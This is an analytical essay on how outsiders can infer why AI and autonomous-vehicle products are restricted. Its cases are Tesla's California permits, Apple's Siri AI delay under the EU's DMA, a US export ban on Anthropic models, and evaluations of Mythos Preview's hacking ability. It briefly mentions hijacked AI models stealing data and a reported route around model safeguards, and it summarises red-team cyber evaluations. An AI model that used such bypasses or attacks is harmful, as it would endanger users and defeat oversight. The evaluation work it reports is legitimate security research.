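Tesla did nothing in 2025 to secure approval for a driverless service in California and logged no autonomous test miles there for the sixth year running, according to state records described in *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the DMV, concluded that regulators are ready and Tesla is not. The records contradict Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who has blamed the state's regulators for the lack of a driverless service. *Tesla vs. Waymo* (EVXL, 2026) reports that in October 2024 he described "quite a long regulatory approval process" and said he would be shocked if Tesla didn't get approval the following year.

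The records show that Tesla hadn't applied in 2025, so slow processing wasn't the obstacle. They are weaker evidence that its cars weren't good enough, because the mileage count excludes driver-assistance software that a human must supervise. Tesla's technology may have covered many California miles that weren't counted. Tesla had also objected to the state's minimum mileage and to its reporting rules for crashes and system failures. The minimum mileage is very unlikely to have been the main problem, since Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles by July 2026. The reporting rules might have been the main problem, either because Tesla wanted to protect its data or because the data would have looked bad.

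Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. A company that pays someone to sit in a driverless taxi gives up much of the saving from not having a driver, so it presumably doubts that the car can operate safely without that person. Removing these employees is therefore a better sign of progress than expanding the service area. But a company can remove them too early, so outsiders need to look at how the cars perform afterwards.

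On an earnings call in July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said the company's 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles had produced "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Tesla decides which incidents count as notable. The distance is also short. A fleet that averaged one notable incident every 200,000 miles would still have about a 15% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

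Tesla then launched the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, in Austin. The cars had eight crashes in about two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver on board. Dividing all eight crashes by the miles driven in service would give twice the service's actual crash rate.

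In August 2026, Nevada approved Tesla and Waymo for paid driverless rides in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) lists limits of 5,000 cars for Tesla and 1,000 for Waymo in the first 12 months. If Tesla has only 100 cars there next summer, the permit won't be the reason. Neither company may serve the Las Vegas airport without separate consent from the county's aviation department, so if the airport is the only gap in a company's service area, the most likely cause is that the company lacks that consent.

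### What the reports record and what firms can hide

Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern, were for years the best-known measure of self-driving systems in California. Companies reported them annually, including the location and circumstances of each. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that the reports cover only testing on the state's public roads, not commercial service, simulations or tests in other states, and that the DMV didn't design the reports for comparing companies.

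The 2026 rules replace disengagements with events that depend less on how readily a driver takes over. One is a hard-braking event during testing, defined by how sharply the car slows on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Another is an immobilization, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Companies also report system failures and the miles they drive.

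A federal order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep some entries confidential, including the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Outsiders need those entries to judge whether a car failed at something its maker designed it to do. Fred Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla's data confirmed driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a median and killed a man, but that the data were redacted. California requires robotaxi companies to give the DMV the full federal report, so the state can see more than the public can.

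Remote help is the least visible part of the system. A remote assistant advises a car that is stuck, while a remote driver steers or brakes it directly. California companies must describe what triggers a request for assistance, how quickly staff respond, and how they decide how many assistants to have on duty, but none of the regular reports counts the requests. A car that stopped every few miles and moved on after an assistant's advice would add nothing to the immobilization total. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post by a critic of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in recent federal crash reports. Those reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, so they can't show how often Tesla's cars need help on other trips.

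### Why raw counts mislead

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used the DMV's figures to criticise Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology. Nuro drove 210,544 test miles with 103 disengagements in 2024, and 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements in 2025:

$$\frac{210{,}544}{103}\approx 2{,}044\qquad\qquad \frac{157{,}561}{244}\approx 646$$

Nuro's cars went less than a third as far between disengagements in 2025. Distance per disengagement is a fairer measure than the raw counts of 103 and 244, but it doesn't show the cause of the drop. The technology may have worsened, or Nuro may have moved its tests to harder roads.

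Suppose the technology didn't change, and in both years safety drivers took over once every 500 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on highways. If 20.5% of the 2024 miles were in the city, there would be about 103 disengagements, 86 in the city and 17 on highways. If the city share rose to 76.2% in 2025, there would be about 244, with 240 in the city and 4 on highways. A change of roads could therefore account for the whole decline. These shares are invented, but they show why a single rate for all roads can't settle the question.

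Tesla's driver-assistance figures raise the same problem. Motorhead reports that the city share of miles rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 safety reports. Non-highway crashes in which an airbag deployed rose by 186% in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026. But such crashes on highways also rose, by 160% to 536, so the move towards city driving can't be the main explanation. Total miles grew too, though more slowly than crashes, according to Motorhead. All of these cars had a human driver, so the figures don't show how well a Tesla robotaxi drives alone.

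Safe Self Drive's *The AV Monthly Supercut* (2026) repeats NHTSA's warning that federal crash totals aren't adjusted for miles driven either. A company with a thousand cars will normally report more crashes than one with fifty, even if its cars are safer.

Other signs can help to explain a limit, although each has more than one possible meaning.

| What outsiders can see | Most likely cause | What else could explain it |
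|---|---|---|
| An employee rides along to monitor the car | The car can't yet manage alone | The regulator requires it |
| The service stops in fog or avoids freeways | The car drives badly in those conditions | A government order, or a company that hasn't paid for the tests |
| Cars often need remote help | Weak driving ability | The company has set its cars to ask early |
| The service opens soon after an approval | The permit was the obstacle | The company applied only when it was nearly ready |
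| Approved districts stay closed | Too few cars, missing maps or low demand | The cars handle those streets badly |
| The company blames a regulator but hasn't applied | Something other than slow processing | The rules cost more than the market is worth |

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the conditions in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

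An outsider can predict when each restriction will end and then see whether it does. If a physician were still approving every prescription after the 300th patient, the reason would be something other than the original plan, perhaps a run of mistakes. If the pilot had reached only 60 patients after a year, low demand would more likely explain the continued approvals.

The thresholds count patients, though, and 100 is a small sample. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100. The chance that none of the first 100 patients is affected is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 patients it is below 1%, so the second stage is a much better test. But by then the physician finds mistakes only after the patient has received the prescription. A condition based on the error rate as well as the number of patients would make each step more informative.

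The schedule loosens the supervision but doesn't expand the list of drugs. Treatments applied to the skin are generally less risky than acne pills, some of which can cause birth defects, so caution plausibly explains why the list is short. Utah also lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, but renewing a prescription is easier because a doctor has already chosen the drug. This suggests that the limits are based on medical risk, although Nolla may also have wanted to start with a simple product it could sell quickly.

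### What general-purpose AI lacks

A general-purpose assistant has no operational design domain in this sense. Its developer may publish a list of supported languages and forbidden uses, but doesn't have to certify the conditions in which the assistant works reliably or switch it off outside them. Nobody publishes the equivalent of miles driven, such as the number of phone calls an assistant attempted, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from its reported failures. When a developer restricts a feature, it seldom says what result would lead it to lift the restriction.

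Licensing every use of such an assistant would be impractical. California needs dozens of pages of rules just for driving, and one assistant may do thousands of tasks. But a developer could use the same method for a single feature. A company that withholds a telephone assistant from Denmark could promise to launch it there once fewer than 2% of 500 supervised calls in Danish fail. If the assistant passed the test and the company still didn't launch it, customers would know that the language wasn't the remaining obstacle.

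A licence may not show why a company restricted its product, because regulators ask whether the product is safe within its limits and have less reason to ask why the company chose them. A robotaxi company that leaves out a poor district because it expects few customers there can describe the boundary truthfully in its application without giving that reason. California's rules also don't require a company to apply for every area its cars could handle, or to serve every area the DMV approves.

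## Comparing countries, products and dates

Developers rarely have to publish the conditions in which a general-purpose assistant works, but anyone can see where and when they offer it. If a company sells an assistant in one place and withholds it in another, some difference between the two probably explains why. Occasionally, a dated government order provides firmer evidence.

### Four comparisons

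An outsider can start by checking whether the company offers the same product in other countries. Suppose it sells a telephone assistant in the UK but not in Ireland. The assistant already works in English, so poor language support can't be the reason. Irish law might be, but Ireland also has far fewer people than the UK, and the company may have decided that Irish sales wouldn't pay for the support staff and lawyers it would need there. The comparison is more informative when the company skips a large market and serves smaller ones nearby.

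Comparing two products in one country removes most of those differences, because the language, the customers and the local staff are the same. This comparison works best when a law covers only one of the products. If a company withholds an assistant from phones, which the law covers, but offers it on laptops, which the law doesn't, the assistant presumably works well enough in that country. But the phone version may have many more users and so need more computing capacity. The company can also influence the result, for instance by offering the laptop version partly to show that the law is to blame.

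Rivals under the same law provide a third comparison. If one of them sells a similar assistant in the country, the law doesn't forbid such products outright. But the rival's product may use less personal data, or the rival may have accepted a legal risk that the first company wouldn't. If all the rivals hold back, they probably have a common reason, but it could be a shortage of chips or a shared wish to get the law changed.

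A company that withdraws a product in the week a law takes effect, and restores it in the week the law is repealed, was probably responding to the law. Longer gaps are harder to interpret because the company may have added a language, hired staff or trained a better model in the meantime. Companies also act before a law takes effect, so an earlier restriction may still be due to the law.

Analysts can combine these comparisons. Suppose that before a new law on phones, a company's features reached the EU one month late on both phones and laptops. Afterwards they arrive seven months late on phones and two months late on laptops. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the change on laptops from the change on phones:

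$$(7-1)-(2-1)=5$$

The extra month on laptops reflects whatever slowed all the company's European launches, such as a shortage of translators. The other five months are the estimated effect of the law. The estimate is right only if, without the law, the two delays would have changed by the same amount. It also combines the time the company needed to comply with any time it spent holding out for a better deal.

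### The Digital Markets Act and Siri AI

Apple announced a rebuilt voice assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. The same day, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple said that Siri AI wouldn't be available on iPhones or iPads in the EU with that autumn's software, and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). It would be available there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

The DMA is a competition law for "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. It applies only to the services for which the European Commission has designated a company. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists Apple's designated services as the App Store, the Safari browser, and the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad. The list does not include the Mac and Vision Pro operating systems.

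The interoperability duty in Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to let other companies use, free of charge, the same operating system features that its own services use. If Siri AI can find a flight time in a user's email and add it to the calendar, a rival assistant must be able to do the same once the user agrees. The gatekeeper may take security measures if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. Fines for breaking the DMA can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements.

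Apple objects that, as regulators interpret this duty, it would have to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a phone as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. The system could then read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's continuing control. Apple points out that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, which would let rival assistants safely use the same functions as Siri AI. The Commission rejected Apple's plan to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary over 18 months.

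Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied on 9 June that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to Reuters' *No tech rule exemption for Apple, EU regulators say*. He said nothing in the DMA stops Apple from introducing new products, and that Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months when it should have looked for a way to comply. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) quotes his analogy that a police officer wouldn't exempt a driver from the speed limit.

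To some extent, Apple and the Commission were describing the same plan in different words. For up to 18 months, Siri AI would have had abilities that rival assistants lacked, which Apple regarded as a safe transition and the Commission regarded as an exemption. But they disagree on a point of fact, since Apple says it designed a solution and the Commission says Apple never developed a concrete proposal that would comply. Apple told Reuters that it had sent regulators a technical proposal six months earlier, so outsiders could judge for themselves if either side published it.

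Both sides could also be right about the cause. Without the DMA, Apple would probably have launched Siri AI on EU iPhones when it launched elsewhere. Apple could still have launched it under the DMA by giving rivals equal access. The restriction therefore depended on both the law and Apple's refusal to meet its conditions. Apple's phrase "will not be able to ship" omits that refusal, and the Commission's phrase "nothing in the DMA prohibits" omits the fines Apple would risk by launching without giving rivals equal access.

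### Was Siri AI ready?

mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) rejects Apple's explanation as a pretext and suspects that Siri AI simply wasn't finished. There are some grounds for this. Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026) notes that the new Siri came after more than a year of delays, and Apple has settled a US case over how it advertised the missing features. Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, reported in October that Siri AI was still a test version even in English, and mobiFlip adds that many languages were missing.

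But Apple released the unfinished version elsewhere, and to Europeans with Macs. In *Siri AI*, Aymeric (2026) found in October that the assistant already answered in French on Macs sold in Europe but remained blocked on iPhones. Apple evidently considered the French support good enough to release on Macs, so it is unlikely that French support delayed the iPhone release.

Ireland is an even better test of the language explanation. Apple's announcement lists all 27 EU countries but not the UK. The list includes Ireland, where people could have used the English version from the start. Market size can't explain the pattern either, because the EU is one of the world's richest markets and the same Apple staff there already support the Mac version. Siri AI runs on Google's Gemini models, which Europeans already use in Google's own products.

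The Mac comparison is weaker evidence against a capacity shortage, since iPhones greatly outnumber Macs. Apple's offer to launch with an 18-month phase-in is stronger evidence. If Apple had lacked the servers, or known that its assistant worked badly, the offer would have been risky, because the Commission might have accepted it. Apple may have been bluffing, confident that the Commission would refuse, but a sincere offer seems more likely.

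Part of the delay may still have been technical. Apple's timetable allowed 18 months to build safe access for rivals, and Regnier said Apple had been "simply unable" to develop interoperability solutions that met EU privacy and security standards. On this view, Siri AI was ready enough, but the connection for rival assistants was unfinished. People outside Apple can't easily tell how much of the 18 months was for engineering and how much was to give Apple a head start.

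Other gaps show how these comparisons can mislead. Siri AI is also missing from Apple Watches in the EU, although the DMA list doesn't include the Watch. Apple says the Watch version needs an iPhone that has Siri AI. Someone who compared only the Watch and the iPhone might wrongly conclude that the law's scope made no difference. Apple also left the EU out when it announced the HomeView, a tablet with a speaker, in October. Schwuchow reports that Apple mentioned the omission in the small print but gave little detail there. The HomeView may also depend on an iPhone, or Apple may have seen little point in selling it without its main feature.

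*Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) reports that China also had to wait. The DMA doesn't apply there, but China has its own approval rules for AI services, so the Chinese delay is only weak evidence against Apple's explanation for Europe.

### Security or bargaining?

If Siri AI was ready, the remaining dispute is about why Apple wouldn't give rivals equal access. The Mac comparison can't settle this, because a company would have the same reason to offer Siri AI on Macs, where it doesn't have to share the assistant's functions, and withhold it from iPhones, where it does, whether it was worried about security, wanted to keep rivals out, or wanted to turn the public against the law.

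Mark Gurman of Bloomberg thinks Apple was counting on frustrated customers to turn public opinion against the regulator, according to Aymeric. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, draws the same conclusion from Gurman's report and calls the tactic blackmail. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, denied this, saying the delay was "not some sort of effort for us to be punitive", according to Gadget Hacks.

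Apple had something to gain from public anger at the law. In its response to an official review in September 2025, Apple (2025) recommended that the EU repeal the DMA and replace it. But a company that sincerely believed the law endangered its customers would also ask for repeal, so the recommendation does little to separate the two motives. Europe accounted for nearly 27% of Apple's sales in its last fiscal year, and a missing assistant may put off some buyers there. Apple's willingness to risk those sales by delaying suggests that it cares a lot about avoiding the duty, but reveals little about why.

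The features Apple withheld are more revealing. It kept all of Siri AI off EU iPhones, including writing tools and an app for looking through past conversations. Rival assistants already offer both without special access to the phone, so it's hard to see how these features would create the danger Apple describes. mobiFlip argues that Apple could have launched a version without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini. Apple might answer that the parts are closely connected and that a reduced Siri would disappoint people. Still, if security were Apple's only concern, it would have had good reason to release whatever it safely could.

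Macs also complicate the security argument, because they have long let users give an app permission to read files and control other apps, and Apple considers that risk acceptable. One reason for stricter safeguards on phones is that people carry them everywhere, keep their bank and health apps on them, and may be less careful about granting permissions. Another is that Apple has always kept the iPhone more closed than the Mac. The DMA allows stricter safeguards on phones, but the two sides disagree about how strict they could be.

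Android may provide a practical test of Apple's warning. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let other companies' AI assistants work on Android phones. Its draft measures, from April, would let the assistants send emails, order food and share photos through the user's apps. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) expected a binding decision by 27 July. Apple's warning will look exaggerated if rival assistants get this access and few people come to harm, but a wave of thefts by hijacked assistants would support it.

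### How the 2024 delay ended

Stan (2026) points out in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple had blamed the DMA for a similar delay before. Apple Intelligence, the company's first set of generative AI features, launched in the United States in late October 2024 and reached EU iPhones about five months later, in April 2025.

The EU hadn't repealed or amended the DMA in the meantime, so the law can't have completely barred the features. Apple may have found a way to comply, received private reassurance from the Commission, or decided that the risk was smaller than it had feared. But the software update that ended the delay also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so a German looking only at the date couldn't tell whether Apple had solved a legal problem or a language problem. Ireland again helps separate the two, because iPhone owners there had to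 wait until April even though the features had worked in English since October.

The dispute over Siri AI also began with hostile statements and moved to friendlier ones. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reported the Commission's description of a call around the end of June between Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, and Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September without Siri AI on EU iPhones. In October it added to its small print that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward.

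By early November, mobiFlip had relayed a journalist's account that the situation was more hopeful than the small print suggested. mobiFlip thought the reason was an agreement in a separate DMA dispute about alternatives to Apple's App Store. This evidence is second-hand, but if it is right, it favours the bargaining explanation, because a deal about app stores does not make rival assistants safer.

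By early December, the delay on EU iPhones had lasted nearly three months. Gurman expected no launch before 2027 and thought the best case was a delay of about five months, until spring. mobiFlip also guessed spring, because it expected Apple to finish Siri AI and add German then. If both happen in one update, as in 2025, the date alone will again be weak evidence of the cause, though other details of the launch could be stronger evidence.

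| What happens when Siri AI reaches EU iPhones | What it would suggest about the delay |
|---|---|
| Rival assistants get equal access the same day | Apple needed time to build the access, or had held out and then given way |
| The Commission has agreed to a phase-in | The Commission's strict reading of the DMA was a large part of the cause |
| Rivals get no new access, and the Commission has granted nothing | The DMA mattered less than Apple said |
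| Irish users get it before the German version is ready | Missing languages were not the main obstacle |

### Meta, Google and OpenAI in Europe

Like Apple, a growing number of technology companies delay features in the EU or withhold them entirely, according to Markeviciute (2026), writing for EU Tech Loop with Euronews. Their reasons seem to vary, even for similar products.

Google left the EU out when it opened its chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, to 180 countries in May 2023. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies on the EU's behalf, said Google hadn't yet given it enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard in the EU in July after further talks. Privacy law is a convincing explanation for at least the last few weeks of the delay, because a named regulator had asked for something specific and Google launched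 soon after dealing with the request.

Meta postponed its assistant in Europe in June 2024, after the same regulator asked it to stop plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta AI opened in the UK in October 2024 but not in the EU until March 2025, with fewer features than in the United States. The UK had kept nearly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, so the five-month difference probably reflects how each regulator applied the law, or how much risk Meta was willing to take, more than the wording of the law.

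OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU or the UK, and added both at the end of February 2025. The DMA doesn't apply in the UK, so it can't explain the delay there. Privacy law could explain both delays, but so could a capacity shortage, because demand was so heavy on the first day that OpenAI had to stop accepting new users. A company can keep demand down while it adds servers by leaving out several large, rich markets, and legal caution may well have influenced which ones OpenAI left out.

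These earlier cases mostly concern privacy. The closest comparison with Siri AI is Gemini Tasks, which also acts in other companies' apps and was still missing from Europe in early December 2026. The DMA imposes the same interoperability duty on Google's Android as on Apple's iPhone system. Since both gatekeepers have held back similar assistants in the same place, the DMA is a more likely cause of both gaps. This pattern doesn't show that complying would be dangerous, because Google and Apple also share an interest in keeping rival assistants at a disadvantage. It would be useful to compare them with a company such as OpenAI, which has no phone operating system to open up. If OpenAI offers an assistant with similar powers throughout the EU, general AI and privacy laws are less likely to explain why the other two are missing.

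### The export directive of June 2026

Sometimes a government orders a restriction. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

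An outsider who didn't know about the directive could easily have blamed the sudden shutdown on one of two other problems. That week Anthropic was apologising for Fable's hidden limits on AI research, and it had already warned subscribers that it was short of capacity.

The dates make those explanations very unlikely. The shutdown began on the day of the directive. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and by the next day Anthropic had restored global access to Fable, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported. Suppose Anthropic had closed the models for some unrelated reason, which was equally likely to begin on any of 90 days and, independently, to end on any of 90 days. The chance of beginning on the day of the directive and ending within a day of its removal would be

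$$\frac{1}{90}\times\frac{2}{90}=\frac{1}{4{,}050}$$

If the directive caused the shutdown, the two dates should match this closely. The evidence favors that explanation so strongly that an analyst's earlier opinion hardly affects the conclusion. Siri AI has no comparable pair of dates, only months of talks that the two sides describe differently.

The directive doesn't fully explain why Anthropic also cut off American customers. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it "did not order a general public shutdown". Anthropic said it couldn't reliably identify foreign nationals, which is plausible for a company that sells to anyone with a payment card and had received the directive late on a Friday afternoon. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, later told AI developers to consider whether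 they need internal controls on users' nationality, which suggests that such controls weren't standard. A total shutdown also gave American customers a reason to complain to the government, much as Apple's delay gave Europeans a reason to complain to Brussels. But Anthropic's obvious legal motive for caution is enough to explain the shutdown.

The government's reason is harder to establish because the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around the models' safeguards, and the administration said it feared that hostile actors might use such a method. If that was the reason, the government used a legal ban to respond to a safety shortfall.

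Politics could also have played a part. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. People who distrust the administration could see the directive as punishment, while those who distrust Anthropic could see it as the natural next step after a company refused to deal with a serious risk.

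How the restriction ended doesn't settle this. In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. This arrangement was much like Anthropic's own restriction of Mythos Preview in April, except that the government set the terms. Anthropic added a safeguard, which officials tested before they lifted the controls. If the models were restored because the safeguard worked, the original concern was probably about safety.

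But Anthropic also made political concessions. It promised to give federal authorities early access to future models to look for weaknesses, and to assign research teams to work on the government's priorities. It also planned a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a safeguard failure is. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could refer to the safeguard, the promises or both. Test results for Fable before and after the change would help show which mattered more. The security explanation would be much stronger if the earlier version had failed badly and the later one had passed, while similar results would make the promises look more important.

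### A request for GPT-5.6

OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model in 2026, at the administration's request. The AFP report carried by Ammon News described a limited release in the United States only. For customers, this was much like the partial return of Mythos, because a few American organisations could use a model that others couldn't. But the causes differ in an important way, because a company can refuse a request.

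The request is therefore only part of the explanation. OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the government's worries, wanted to stay on good terms with a powerful customer, or had planned a small launch anyway. It also released GPT-6 Astra in stages that September, so limited first releases were not unusual for the company. A launch schedule from before the request that promised worldwide access would be strong evidence that the government changed the outcome.

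A request may also carry an implied threat. Anthropic's experience showed other developers that the government was prepared to use export controls against a model already on sale. OpenAI's lawyers would have had to consider that when advising the company how to answer, even if the request mentioned no penalty. In that situation, "the government asked us to" may understate the pressure on a company, but a company that wanted a small launch for its own reasons could also say it to avoid explaining those reasons.

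## Tests by outsiders

Some reasons for a restriction are claims about the system itself. If a company says that a model is too dangerous to release, or too weak to sell in Denmark, outsiders may be able to test the claim. They can examine the restricted model directly if the company permits it. If it doesn't, they can check whether models already on sale do the same things. They can also send many requests to a public service and use statistics to look for unannounced changes.

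### The British tests of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it mainly cited the model's hacking skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the model and published its own results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

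Each of these tasks tests a single skill, so AISI also built simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. None of the comparison models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had finished it. The best of them, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. But it got stuck among the site's ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

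Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI already sold to the public, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more by luck about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and that is better evidence that it had improved.

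GPT-5.5 did as well on The Last Ones as Mythos Preview had in April, so by May Anthropic was no longer the only company with a model that could do this. The restriction could still serve a purpose, because AISI measured what the models could do, and the safeguards on a public model may stop customers from using all of its abilities.

AISI disclosed that its simulated networks had no defensive software or staff defending them, and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also told the models to attack and gave them access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

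Other features of the tests probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI capped each attempt on a network at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the cap. Some of the shorter tasks had also become too easy to measure a model's full ability. The six longest would take an expert 8 to 12 hours each, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens.

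### Small models and the same flaws

Anthropic had publicised several old software flaws that Mythos Preview found, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone could check whether cheaper models would notice the same flaws. Stanislav Fort did so for AISLE, a company he founded that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws.

For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the one faulty function from FreeBSD, another operating system, and explained what it was for. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, an open-weight model, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, although the prompt hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. Only one model worked out the whole problem, and another got part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, called the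 OpenBSD code robust.

After a reader raised the question, Fort also tested whether the models could tell when the FreeBSD function had been repaired. Most could not. Together, the models reported a flaw in every run on the faulty code and in 13 of 19 runs (68%) on the repaired code, so a report had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Three of the models reported a flaw in every run on both versions, so their reports had a ratio of 1 and were no evidence of a flaw.

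Fort's next experiment dealt with part of this problem. *System Over Model* describes a simple program that feeds every file in a project to a cheap model, asks it for flaws, and then has it review each finding sceptically. Nobody picks out the suspicious function beforehand. Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18, a likelihood ratio of 13. These counts exclude any false alarms about other flaws in the same file.

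Fort then ran the program on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code. It reported hundreds of possible flaws, and he examined the 30 or 40 most promising with help from coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. All the experiments in the article cost less than $100. But the program would have missed most of the 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used security library, and Fort does not report that it rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

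Fort concludes that the advantage in this field lies in the system built around a model, not in the model. AISLE makes such systems, so it gains if customers agree. However, it published its prompts and the models' answers. Fort also lists the main weaknesses of the first experiment: the models saw only the relevant code, sometimes with hints, and had no tools for running it. He accepts that Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable and disputes only how exclusive its abilities are.

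In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells tools for scanning code, tested five models on the same two flaws without hints, giving each model eight attempts at each file. None reliably found either flaw, and Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD one all eight times. When Semgrep showed the models only the faulty function, they did much better, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt. Narrowing the search evidently makes the flaws much easier to find, though Semgrep has a commercial interest in this finding because its products narrow the search.

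Yet Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* adds that it did so in all three runs. GPT-5.4 missed the flaw every time. Vidoc ran both models inside an open-source coding agent, a program that lets a model work in steps and use tools. The same model's results can therefore vary widely between companies' tests, so a reader who hears that a public model "failed to match" a restricted one should ask how the testers set up the public model.

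### Why both results can be right

Many commentators treated AISLE's results as a rebuttal of Anthropic's, but AISLE and AISI measured different things. A model that spots a flaw in a page of supplied code has completed one step. To finish The Last Ones it has to complete 32 in a row. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that a single failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step with probability p finishes with probability p³²:

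$$0.90^{32}\approx 0.03\qquad\qquad 0.963^{32}\approx 0.30$$

On a 32-step task, a model that is right 90% of the time at each step would finish about 3 attempts in 100, while one that is right 96.3% of the time would finish about 30. The two would look almost the same on a single step. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can retry a step, but they show how AISLE could find little difference between models on short tasks while AISI found a large one on long tasks.

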